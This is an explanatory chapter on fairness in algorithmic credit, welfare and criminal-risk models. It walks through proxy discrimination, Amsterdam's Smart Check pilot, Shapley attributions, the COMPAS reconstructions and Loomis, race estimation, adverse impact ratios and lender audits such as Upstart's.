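Half the borrowers in each postcode are in group A and half are in group B, and the same is true at each income level. A compliance officer who reviews inputs one at a time, as many US lenders do, would find no link between either input and race. But someone who knows both a borrower's postcode and income can guess the borrower's race correctly 90 percent of the time.

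A model that adds a fixed number of points for the postcode and another for income would give everybody a risk of 15 percent. A model that can treat each combination of postcode and income separately would give people either 11 or 19 percent. The average would be 11.8 percent in group A and 18.2 percent in group B, which restores 6.4 of the 10 points of difference between the races. This model would also overstate the risk of the 20 members of group A whose postcode and income are typical of B, scoring them at 19 percent when only 10 percent of them default.

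Real inputs are rarely so neatly balanced, but a lender may have hundreds of them. Blattner and Nelson found that machine-learning models could predict minority status from credit reports better than a simple logistic regression could. But this does not prove that a model predicting default gains from inferring race. Auditors have to examine how a particular model uses its inputs to find out whether it relies on a proxy.

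### Do flexible mortgage models gain by inferring race?

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) examines this question for US mortgages by comparing traditional default models with machine learning. The paper distinguishes two ways in which a more flexible model can change who gets credit. The first, which it calls triangulation, is that the model can infer a characteristic the lender has excluded, as in the postcode example. The second is that the model can describe the relationship between permitted inputs and default more accurately.

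A more flexible model can widen racial gaps even if it infers nothing about anyone's race. Suppose that, regardless of race, 20 percent of low-income borrowers default, as do 5 percent of middle-income and 5 percent of high-income borrowers. If the three income levels are equally common, a straight line fitted to these rates predicts 17.5, 10 and 2.5 percent. A flexible model predicts the correct rates of 20, 5 and 5 percent. This raises the predicted risk for low-income borrowers, so a racial group with many of them may pay more on average.

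Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately unlikely to gain from machine learning. In their model of the credit market, machine learning increased differences in interest rates both between and within racial groups. They attribute these changes mainly to flexibility, not to triangulation. Deleting every proxy for race would therefore not have prevented most of the increase. The finding comes from one set of mortgage data, and a lender with richer data on where people live or shop could get a different result.

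### Less informative credit files

A credit score can also disadvantage a group if it is based on too little information about its members. In the earlier example of two groups with equal base rates, a calibrated score gave members of one group risks of either 20 or 80 percent, and members of the other, whose records were less informative, either 40 or 60 percent. A lender that accepts risks up to 30 percent would approve half of the first group and nobody in the second.

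Blattner and Nelson looked for this in TransUnion credit records linked to data on names, addresses and mortgages. They used the names and addresses to infer minority status, grouping all racial and ethnic minorities together. The AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was 7 percent lower for minority mortgage applicants than for others. It was 9 percent lower for applicants in the bottom quarter of incomes.

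Blattner and Nelson tested whether a better model would close the gap. They trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 items from credit reports. A single formula might suit the majority best, or minority applicants might be too few to influence it, so they fitted a separate model for each group and also reweighted the data so that the groups counted equally. Neither change affected the gap much. Fuster and colleagues estimated a similar benefit from treating the groups separately.

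Differences in the credit files explained more of the gap, roughly half. Scores had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which makes later defaults harder to predict. Most of the rest of the gap was among people with no default on file. Adding records of payday loans did not help, and Blattner and Nelson suggest that less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict.

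They estimate that equally precise scores would shrink the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people to whom lending was already efficient. These figures are less certain than the measured gap in AUC because they depend on a model of lenders' decisions that leaves out loan pricing and assumes bell-shaped distributions of risk and noise.

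Noise also makes calibration tests harder to interpret. When a score is noisy, people's true risk tends to lie nearer their group's average than the score suggests. If two groups have different averages, people with the same score will default at different rates depending on their group, even though the score's errors favour neither group. The noise can also persist, because people whom lenders refuse build up less credit history for later scores to use.

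### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam made unusual efforts to avoid these difficulties but still ran into most of them with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications investigators should examine for errors or fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained the model and its test results and published their findings in June 2025. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces the main story.

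The city chose a model that people can read. The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode, the last because it was a likely proxy for ethnicity. But the training data were 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn only from people whom officials had already decided to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

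It tested the first model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants:

| | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 14% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 67% |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men also fared worse than women. The predictive values show the opposite disparity, as they did with COMPAS. The counts imply base rates, which rest on the judgments of city staff, of 47 percent for Dutch citizens and 60 percent for others, so equalizing every row was impossible.

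The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. In the reweighted data, non-Western applicants therefore deserved investigation less often than in the original data. This removed nearly all of the gap by nationality on the chosen measure. But the gap in predictive value grew, and so did the model's existing tendency to wrongly flag full-time parents, which the city had not checked for.

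From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

The excess of investigations probably arose because the model was trained on data in which most cases deserved investigation, which led it to overstate the risk of ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off could have fixed this, but it found the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance may account for part of that bias, because there were so few applications. The analysis also depends on totals that the city calculated, since privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records.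 The city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results.

In November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to screening applications by themselves, although the city's tests had found that they were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias among its staff, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

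## Looking inside the model: what explanations show and miss

Amsterdam's welfare model was simple enough to read, but the city found its biases only by testing it on applications. Reading a model shows how it turns inputs into a score, but not necessarily whether the scores are biased. Some models are short enough for anyone to read, but for others auditors need tools that explain the output. If the formula is secret, as with COMPAS, outsiders have to reconstruct it from the scores.

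### Models that anyone can read

A point scorecard is one of the simplest readable models. An invented lender might estimate the risk of default like this:

| | Percentage points of risk |
|---|---|
| Every applicant | 5 |
| Low income | 10 |
| Short credit history | 10 |
| A missed payment in the past year | 20 |
| Low income and a missed payment together | 10 more |

If every line applies to an applicant, their risk is 55 percent. An inspector can see that the list omits race and sex, and can ask the lender to justify each line.

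A readable model can also be a single rule. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, give an example that an algorithm found in criminal records. It predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. A reader can see without any data that the rule treats a 20-year-old man differently from a 20-year-old woman with the same record. It also flags a 19-year-old man with no record but not an 18-year-old man with no record, which is hard to justify. Rudin and colleagues use the rule to show that people can criticize a model when they can see what it computes, and they don't recommend adopting it.

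### Dividing one score among its inputs

Nobody can read a model with hundreds of interacting inputs this way. Feature attribution instead divides the model's output for one person among the inputs that produced it. A common method uses Shapley values, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP is the best-known version for statistical models.

The 10 points in the scorecard's last line belong to income and missed payments jointly, so dividing them between the two requires a method. Suppose half of all applicants have a low income, half have a short history and a fifth have missed a payment, and that missed payments are equally common at both income levels. The average risk is then 20 percent. For an applicant with a risk of 55 percent, the method must divide the 35 points above the average among the features.

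1. Before anything is known about the applicant, the expected score is the average, 20.
2. Reveal that the applicant has a low income, and average over everyone's values for the other two inputs. The expected score rises to 26, so income gets 6 points.
3. Reveal the missed payment. The expected score rises to 50, so the missed payment gets 24 points.
4. Reveal the short history. The score reaches 55, so history gets 5 points.
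5. Repeat this for every possible order and average the results.

| Order of revealing | Low income | Missed payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, payment, history | 6 | 24 | 5 |
| Income, history, payment | 6 | 24 | 5 |
| Payment, income, history | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Payment, history, income | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| History, income, payment | 6 | 24 | 5 |
| History, payment, income | 10 | 20 | 5 |
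| Average | 8 | 22 | 5 |

In general, if v(S) is the expected score once the inputs in the set S are known, and there are n inputs, the attribution to input j is

φ_j = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with j added) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. For income, this gives 1/3 × 6 + 1/6 × 10 + 1/6 × 6 + 1/3 × 10 = 8, the same as the table.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists four properties of Shapley values. The attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score. Two inputs that contribute equally in every combination get equal attributions. An input that makes no difference in any combination gets zero. If a score is the sum of two models' scores, each input's attribution is the sum of its attributions in those models. Calculating the values exactly requires eight averages for three inputs but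 more than a billion for 30, so software estimates them. FastSHAP, for example, trains a neural network to produce them.

### Tracing a gap between groups

An auditor can calculate attributions for everyone and average them by group. Suppose half of the lender's applicants are in group A and half are in group B, and the three inputs are unrelated within each group.

| | Share in A / B | Average attribution in A / B | Contribution to the gap |
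|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 60% / 40% | +1.2 / −1.2 | 2.4 |
| Missed payment | 20% / 20% | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Short history | 70% / 30% | +2.0 / −2.0 | 4.0 |
| Average score | | 23.2 / 16.8 | 6.4 |

Credit history produces most of the gap. A missed payment lowered the example applicant's score by 22 points, far more than any other input, but missed payments are equally common in both groups and so contribute nothing to the gap. An auditor who looked only at the reasons for individual refusals would focus on the wrong input. A plaintiff looking for a less discriminatory alternative would start with credit history.

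Attributions can also reveal unequal treatment behind equal scores. Suppose a model gives the same score to two applicants with identical finances but different races. For one, debt adds 8 points and income subtracts 8, while for the other, debt adds 2 and income subtracts 2. Comparing their scores would not reveal this difference. *Fairness of Explanations* proposes a test that requires people with the same relevant inputs to have the same distribution of explanations in every group, and this model would fail it.

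### Justification and error rates

The calculation of Shapley values uses the model and its inputs but not the borrowers' outcomes, so it can't establish whether an input's weight is justified.

Suppose the scorecard is right and a short history raises the risk of default by 10 points. Alternatively, suppose history length has nothing to do with default, and everyone's risk is 5 points higher than the other lines imply. The true default rates would then be 21.2 percent in group A and 18.8 percent in group B, so the scorecard would overstate A's risk by 2 points and understate B's by 2. The attributions would be identical in both cases, with 4 points of the gap assigned to history. Only repayment data can distinguish the two cases. Even if history length does predict default, whether the lender may use it is a legal and moral question.

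The attributions also don't show the error rates. If the scorecard's risk estimates are correct and the lender refuses everyone with a risk above 30 percent, it refuses 12 percent of the people who would repay in group A and 8 percent in group B. If it lowers the cut-off to 20 percent, these false positive rates rise to 47 and 24 percent. The attributions stay the same because they explain the score, not the decision.

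### When race gets zero

An attribution of zero for race is weak evidence that a model has no racial disparity. In the earlier example of 400 borrowers, postcode and income together acted as a proxy for race. The model assigned each borrower a risk of 11 or 19 percent, and its average score was 6.4 percentage points higher in group B than in group A.

Suppose an auditor adds race to the list of inputs to explain, even though the model does not use it. One borrower, a member of group B with a low income and a northern postcode, has a score of 19, which is 4 points above the average. How many of those 4 points the tool attributes to race depends on how it fills in the inputs that are still unknown. It can draw their values from all borrowers, or only from borrowers who have the same values as this borrower for the inputs already revealed.

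| Attribution to | Drawing from all borrowers | Drawing from similar borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 2.13 |
| Postcode | 2 | 0.93 |
| Income | 2 | 0.93 |

If the tool draws from all borrowers, it assigns zero to race because changing race never changes the model's output. Postcode and income each account for half of the gap between the groups. An auditor who checked them one at a time would find that neither is related to race, and might wrongly conclude that the gap is also unrelated to race.

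If the tool draws from similar borrowers, as the formula in *Fairness of Explanations* does, it attributes more than half of the 4 points to race. Learning that someone belongs to group B raises their expected score from 15 to 18.2, even though the model never receives race as an input. This version can expose a proxy, but a careless reader might take it as proof that the lender entered race into the model.

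Both columns are correct Shapley values for the same borrower and the same model. A reported attribution to race is therefore close to useless as evidence about discrimination without a description of how the tool filled in the unknown inputs.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the model to reach another decision. At a cut-off of 30 percent, the applicant with a risk of 55 percent would have got the loan if they had not missed the payment, because their risk would have been 25 percent. They would also have got it with both a high income and a long credit history, but neither alone would have been enough. Such explanations are easier to act on than a list of attributions.

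They can also show that some refused applicants would find it harder than others to qualify later. In the invented population, 48 percent of refused applicants in group A but only 21 percent in group B are like this applicant, in that they could not qualify by improving income alone or by building a longer history alone.

An auditor can test whether a model directly uses a protected attribute by changing only that attribute and running the model again. If a woman's score changes when the auditor enters "male", the model uses sex. If the score stays the same, the model may still use a proxy for sex, since the auditor didn't change the other inputs. Under a stricter standard, counterfactual fairness, the auditor also changes everything that the protected attribute would have affected. For example, the auditor has to estimate whether an applicant would have had a longer credit history if she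 had been white. This requires assumptions about cause and effect that neither the model nor the lender's records can supply.

### A sentence based partly on a secret formula

All these methods require access to the model, or at least the ability to run it on chosen inputs. Defendants scored with COMPAS have neither. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided whether this violates their right to due process.

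Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the rating along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. The judge sentenced him to six years of confinement followed by five years of supervision. The report that contained the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison.

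Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept the weights secret. He also objected that the score relied on group data and took gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, and that the judge had seen the same report. It held that a court may consider COMPAS if the score is not the determining factor. The trial judge had said the sentence would have been the same without the score.

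The court also required four warnings to the judge in any presentence report with a COMPAS score: the formula is secret, nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, some studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and such tools need constant monitoring. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

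Checking the answers can catch a wrong number of arrests, but it can't reveal how much each arrest adds to the score. After a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, he found a mistake on his COMPAS form but could not show that it had changed his score. The warnings have a similar weakness, because a judge who learns that a score may be unfair to minorities still doesn't know whether to adjust it, or by how much.

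### Reconstructing COMPAS from its scores

ProPublica published thousands of COMPAS scores with each defendant's age, race and criminal record, and outside researchers used them to work out what the formula depends on.

Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, measured how much of the variation in 4,020 defendants' violence scores each factor explained. Age alone explained 57 percent, which is the source of the often-repeated figure of about 60 percent. Criminal history alone explained about 20 percent, and race and gender together explained 10 percent. The seven factors they tested together explained 72 percent, and leaving out age reduced this by 48 percentage points. Age alone explained only 27 percent of the variation in the general recidivism score.

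The 57 percent describes differences in scores between people, not the share of any one defendant's score that comes from age. Some of it may also be due to factors that vary with age but were missing from the data, such as employment. Stevenson and Slobogin reply that this makes little practical difference, because young people get much higher scores either way. On average, 18-year-olds scored twice as high as 40-year-olds. They are concerned because courts usually treat youth as a reason for leniency, while a label such as "high risk of violence" suggests bad character. A judge who doesn't know that the label mostly reflects age may punish a defendant more harshly for being young.

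In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin and colleagues tried to isolate the exact contribution of age:

1. Northpointe's guide presents the score as a weighted sum in which only current age and age at first arrest can lower the total.
2. At any given age, the lowest score should therefore belong to someone with no earlier record whose first arrest has just happened.
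3. On a plot of scores against age, the lower edge then shows the contribution of age alone. If the formula in the guide were exact, the edge would be a straight line.
4. The edge was curved. The raw violence score fell by about 0.2 a year up to age 22, but by less than 0.03 a year after 48.
5. They subtracted this curve from everybody's score and tested whether race helped to predict what was left. It barely did. For the general score, the typical error of their best model fell from 0.521 to 0.506 when they added race.

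They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. This weakens ProPublica's finding that Black defendants got higher scores than similar white defendants. ProPublica's regression used three broad age groups, one of which ran from 25 to 45. On the reconstructed curve, a 26-year-old's raw general score is 0.64 higher than a 40-year-old's with the same record, but the regression put them in the same age group. The median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so some of the effect of age could have looked like an effect of race.

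Only Northpointe can confirm the reconstruction, and Rudin and colleagues did not have defendants' answers to the questions on education, work and drug use. The criminal records they had explained surprisingly little of the remaining score, which suggests that the missing answers matter a lot. If those answers were strong proxies for race, adding race should have improved the predictions more than it did. But this test would not detect any effect of race already reflected in criminal history.

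Rudin and colleagues also criticized Stevenson and Slobogin for using only linear models. That objection is weak because Stevenson and Slobogin gave each year of age its own term, so the effect of age could take any shape. The objection that unmeasured answers may distort the result is stronger, and Stevenson and Slobogin had already raised it.

### Should transparency come before fairness measures?

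Rudin and colleagues concluded from this work that the debate over fairness criteria has stalled because the criteria conflict, and that courts should first insist on models whose formula everyone can see. They argue that people can debate a known formula more productively, and that a defendant is entitled to a decision that someone can check.

Their example is a rule that predicts an arrest for anyone aged 24 or younger. Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger, so the rule's false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for them, and its false negative rate about 10 points lower. These gaps are roughly half as large as those of COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues cite another simple model, based on age and prior offenses, whose gaps are as large as those of COMPAS. Anyone can see where the disparity in the age rule comes from, so people can debate whether courts should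 use age, but finding the disparity required an outcome audit.

A second reason for transparency is that scores can be based on wrong data. If staff enter 1 percent of answers wrongly, about 75 percent of forms with 137 independent answers would contain at least one mistake, and 40 percent would contain more than one. Rudin and colleagues overstate this when they say almost every long questionnaire would contain several. By their later count, the violence score uses at most 26 of the questions. About 23 percent of forms would have a mistake among those, which is still a lot for decisions about someone's freedom. They also found people with long records and very low scores, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges who got the lowest possible violence score. Data entry errors happen with public formulas too. In California, a mistyped criminal history in a much simpler system led to the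 release of a defendant who, by their account, then killed a bystander.

The evidence suggests that secrecy doesn't make up for these drawbacks with better predictions. In 2018 Dressel and Farid reported that a model with only two inputs, age and the number of previous convictions, was about as accurate as COMPAS. They also asked 400 people recruited online to predict rearrest from short descriptions of defendants. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* recounts that these participants were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS.

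In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, Equivant objected that the COMPAS risk assessment has six inputs, not 137, and that most of the questions concern a person's needs. Equivant also suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested their two-input model on the same data, which can exaggerate accuracy. With two inputs and thousands of defendants, any exaggeration would be small. Equivant took the two-input model's equal accuracy as support for COMPAS. The result does support the claim that COMPAS predicts about as well as other tools, but it gives a court no reason to prefer a secret formula to a simple one with two inputs.

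Six commentaries accompanied the 2020 paper, and Rudin and colleagues answered them in *Broader Issues*. Jackson and Mendoza, writing for Northpointe, said that the formula in the guide was an informal description for practitioners and that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its logic. Rudin and colleagues replied that the guide prints an equation, and that the agencies' access does not help the person being scored. But Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges in their reconstruction. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, they found a clearer link between the score and criminal history. Their earlier suggestion that the score hardly depends on criminal history may therefore have come from using the wrong data, the kind of mistake they blame on secrecy. By then Northpointe was seeking a patent, which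 would make the model public.

Other commentators doubted that a public formula is enough. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Chouldechova agreed that transparency is fundamentally important. But she noted that risk is only one part of a court's decision and that no formula exists for the rest. She also argued that bias from unrepresentative data may be as hard to find in a simple model as in a complex one. The health-care score that predicted cost supports this argument, since simple statistics on patients' health were enough to reveal its bias. Rudin and colleagues answered that readable models have other benefits, such as helping a judge combine the score with facts not in the database.

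In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court relied on judges' freedom to discount the score, but the law professor Brandon Garrett argued that a judge who doesn't know how many points came from age or past arrests can't sensibly adjust it. Garrett also cautioned, in the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Justice in Forensic Algorithms*, that findings about one tool in one county may not apply elsewhere, since many risk assessments are neither secret nor complicated.

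### How far auditors can rely on explanations

The case for banning complex models is weaker for credit. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about a lender's model. It shows that restricting lenders to fully transparent models is inefficient if the lender's aims are not too far from the regulator's and the best predictions need a complex model. In the paper's empirical applications, both the lender and the regulator preferred the complex model. This is compatible with the argument about COMPAS, because the best predictions of recidivism do not appear to need a complex model.

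Blattner and colleagues also found that the regulator should choose its explanation tool carefully. Many tools are designed to keep as much information as possible about the model overall, so they describe its average behaviour. If the regulator could see only one input to the invented scorecard, such a tool would report the missed payment, which explains 59 percent of the variation in scores but none of the gap between groups A and B. A tool designed to explain the gap would report credit history instead, but to choose that tool the regulator has to know which problem it is looking for.

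Some tools explain a complex model by fitting a simpler one that imitates it, but the simpler model's average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for a minority group. Suppose it matches the lender's decision for 98 percent of 900 majority applicants but only 70 percent of 100 minority applicants. It would match about 95 percent of all decisions and look reliable, while being wrong for 30 of the 100 applicants an auditor is most concerned about. *Fairness of Explanations* (2026) cites research that found lower-quality explanations for demographic minorities.

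Explanations can also differ between models that predict equally well. For every model of the COMPAS scores that used race, Rudin and colleagues found one without race that was almost as accurate, so the weight on race in any single reconstruction is weak evidence of how COMPAS works. One response is to examine many models together. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* measures the importance of race and five other inputs across 350 nearly optimal models of recidivism. This approach suits questions about which inputs an accurate model needs, but an auditor who wants to know whether a particular lender's model discriminates still has to examine that model.

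People can also manipulate explanation tools to make a discriminatory model look fair. *Fairness of Explanations* argues that even without manipulation, no explanation produced after the fact can certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because certification depends on causal assumptions that the data can't confirm. This limits what an auditor can conclude from a clean result much more than from a bad one. For example, if changing only an applicant's sex changes the score, the model uses sex, whatever its other explanations suggest.

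There is less evidence on what people do with explanations. Some methods helped people spot bias in the experiment on hate-speech models, but this may be harder in a credit model with hundreds of inputs. *Fairness of Explanations* recommends that audits end with a test on human readers. It also notes that no existing measure captures whether people in different groups can understand an explanation and act on it equally well.

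## Auditing lenders: the law, denial reasons and fairer substitute models

US lenders routinely compare approval rates between groups and use explanation tools to tell applicants why they were refused. Until July 2026, one federal regulation gave them a reason to do both. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the main federal rules on consumer credit, then removed the disparate-impact test from that regulation but kept the duty to give reasons. Lenders still have to watch for disparate impact under other federal and state laws.

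### Estimating race

To compare groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to them. Federal law requires most mortgage lenders to ask applicants about race, but it generally forbids the question for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Auditors of those loans estimate race instead. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames and neighborhoods:

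P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in her neighborhood. The probability that she is Black is then 0.4 × 4 / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1), or 73 percent. The formula assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated among people of the same race. Auditors estimate sex from first names.

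### The adverse impact ratio

The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by that of a comparison group, usually white applicants or men. Many auditors look more closely when it falls below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule for employment, or below a stricter limit such as 0.9.

When an auditor has to estimate race, the ratio depends on how the auditor uses the estimates. Suppose 5,000 people, all Black or white, apply for a loan. BISG gives 1,000 of them an 80 percent probability of being Black, and the lender approves 50 percent of this group. BISG gives the other 4,000 a 10 percent probability, and the lender approves 70 percent of them.

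| How the auditor assigns race | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each person partly in both groups, by probability | 57% | 69% | 0.82 |
| Count everyone above 50 percent as Black, the rest as white | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |
| True race, in one possible case | 50% | 71% | 0.70 |

The lender passes the four-fifths rule by the first method and fails it by the second. The first method is accurate only if race makes no difference to approval among people with the same estimate. In the last row race does make a difference, so counting by probability hides much of the gap in approval rates. The lender approves 47 percent of the Black applicants and 62 percent of the white applicants in the first set of 1,000, and 55 and 72 percent in the other set.

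Auditors also check whether chance could explain a gap. With 1,200 Black and 3,800 white applicants, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 percentage points, but with 12 and 38 applicants it could easily produce one of 12 points.

The ratio can hide large relative differences in refusal rates when a lender approves nearly everyone. Approval rates of 95 and 98 percent give a ratio of 0.97, although the lender refuses the first group two and a half times as often as the second. The ratio also leaves out people who never applied and does not cover interest rates, which auditors have to compare separately.

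### Justifying a model and looking for a better one

A low ratio starts an inquiry. Under the traditional disparate-impact test, the lender could defend a model that served a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory model would serve that need equally well. To test the defense, an auditor checks whether the scores predict default on loans left out of the training data, then retrains the model without each suspicious input in turn. An input that adds a lot to the gap between groups and almost nothing to accuracy is hard to justify.

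The search for a less discriminatory alternative goes further and compares whole models. Take a lender with 2,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B, and two inputs:

| The applicant has | Group A | Group B | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long credit history and a steady bank balance | 450 | 350 | 3% |
| A long credit history only | 250 | 150 | 9% |
| A steady bank balance only | 180 | 220 | 9% |
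| Neither | 120 | 280 | 25% |

The comparison of three simple models below assumes that a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns. A profit of 1 is the amount earned on one repaid loan.

| The model approves people with | Approved in A / B | Adverse impact ratio | Default rate | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long credit history | 700 / 500 | 0.71 | 5% | 600 |
| A steady bank balance | 630 / 570 | 0.90 | 5% | 600 |
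| Either | 880 / 720 | 0.82 | 6% | 640 |

A lender that has always relied on credit history could switch to bank balances and narrow the gap without losing profit. The two models give different decisions for 800 people, but those people carry the same risk, so the lender's profit is the same whichever 400 of them get a loan.

Such alternatives often exist because lenders have hundreds of overlapping inputs, and many combinations of them predict default about equally well but rank individual applicants differently. Ordinary training settles on one combination partly by chance and doesn't favor the one with the smallest disparity. To find a better one, developers drop inputs, change settings or add a penalty for disparity, and plot each model's accuracy against its adverse impact ratio. Coston and colleagues developed a way to find the range of disparities among all models of nearly equal accuracy.

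Some of the improvement may be luck. A developer who tries 1,000 models and keeps the one with the smallest gap has partly selected for chance patterns in that sample, and should measure the gap again on new applicants. There is also less room for improvement when a lender already uses its inputs well. The third model in the table earns the most, so a lender that already uses it can raise the ratio to 0.90 only by giving up 6 percent of its profit. That change would also cut approvals in group B from 720 to 570. The ratio would improve because group A would lose even more loans, which is a good reason to check the number of approvals as well as the ratio.

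### Reasons for denial

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't just tell them that their score was too low. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant would not see how they relate to repaying a loan. Regulation B makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires it to disclose the score and the main factors behind it.

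For scoring systems, the commentary accepts two ways to pick the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 60 points:

| Factor | This applicant | Average, all applicants | Average, people who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 25 | 30 | 35 |
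| Existing debt | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Total | 47 | 72 | 61 |

Compared with all applicants, this person's main problem is a short credit history, which scores 12 points below average. Compared with people who just passed, the main problem is the person's payment record, which scores 10 points lower. Both notices would be lawful, but the second is more useful to someone who wants to know what kept them from getting a loan.

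For a complex model, lenders can replace the points with Shapley values, which divide a score among its inputs, but they still have to choose a comparison group. They must then turn the inputs into written reasons. For example, a missed payment might lower an applicant's score by 10 points, while twelve inputs about card balances lower it by 2 points each. The missed payment ranks first if the lender lists every input separately, but card balances rank first, with 24 points, if the lender adds them together. Two lenders with identical models could therefore send different reasons to the same person.

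These notices help people correct mistakes in their files and decide what to improve. But as in the earlier scorecard example, they are a poor guide to what causes a gap between groups.

### Apple Card, Upstart and Earnest

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, and examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. The department reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, whether deliberate or through disparate impact. Men and women with similar credit records generally got similar results. In the cases behind the complaints, the bank could point to differences in credit scores, debts, income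 or missed payments. Spouses who share their money can have very different credit files, for instance if one of them is only an authorized user on the other's card.

The department did criticize the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, which had left customers guessing at the reasons for its decisions. Its main finding rests on comparing men and women with similar credit records, which can show whether the bank treated them alike but not whether the records themselves put women at a disadvantage. Linda Lacewell, who then led the department, called the inquiry a reminder that disparities in access to credit persist.

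In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning, by submitting loan inquiries that differed in the applicant's college. It found that a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay nearly $3,500 more over five years than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. A handful of inquiries can show that a model responds to an input, but they can't measure the input's effect on all applicants. Upstart then agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor.

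The monitor had the data for a full audit. It found that Upstart approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants, by a margin too large to be due to chance, and it identified an alternative model with a smaller gap. Upstart objected that the alternative was less accurate. The final report, in March 2024, recorded that the monitor and Upstart could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up. The monitor wanted to accept small losses within the model's margin of statistical uncertainty, but Upstart did not agree to that approach. The same question arises in choosing between the last two models in the table above, because the law's phrase "as well" does not specify whether a 6 percent loss is too much.

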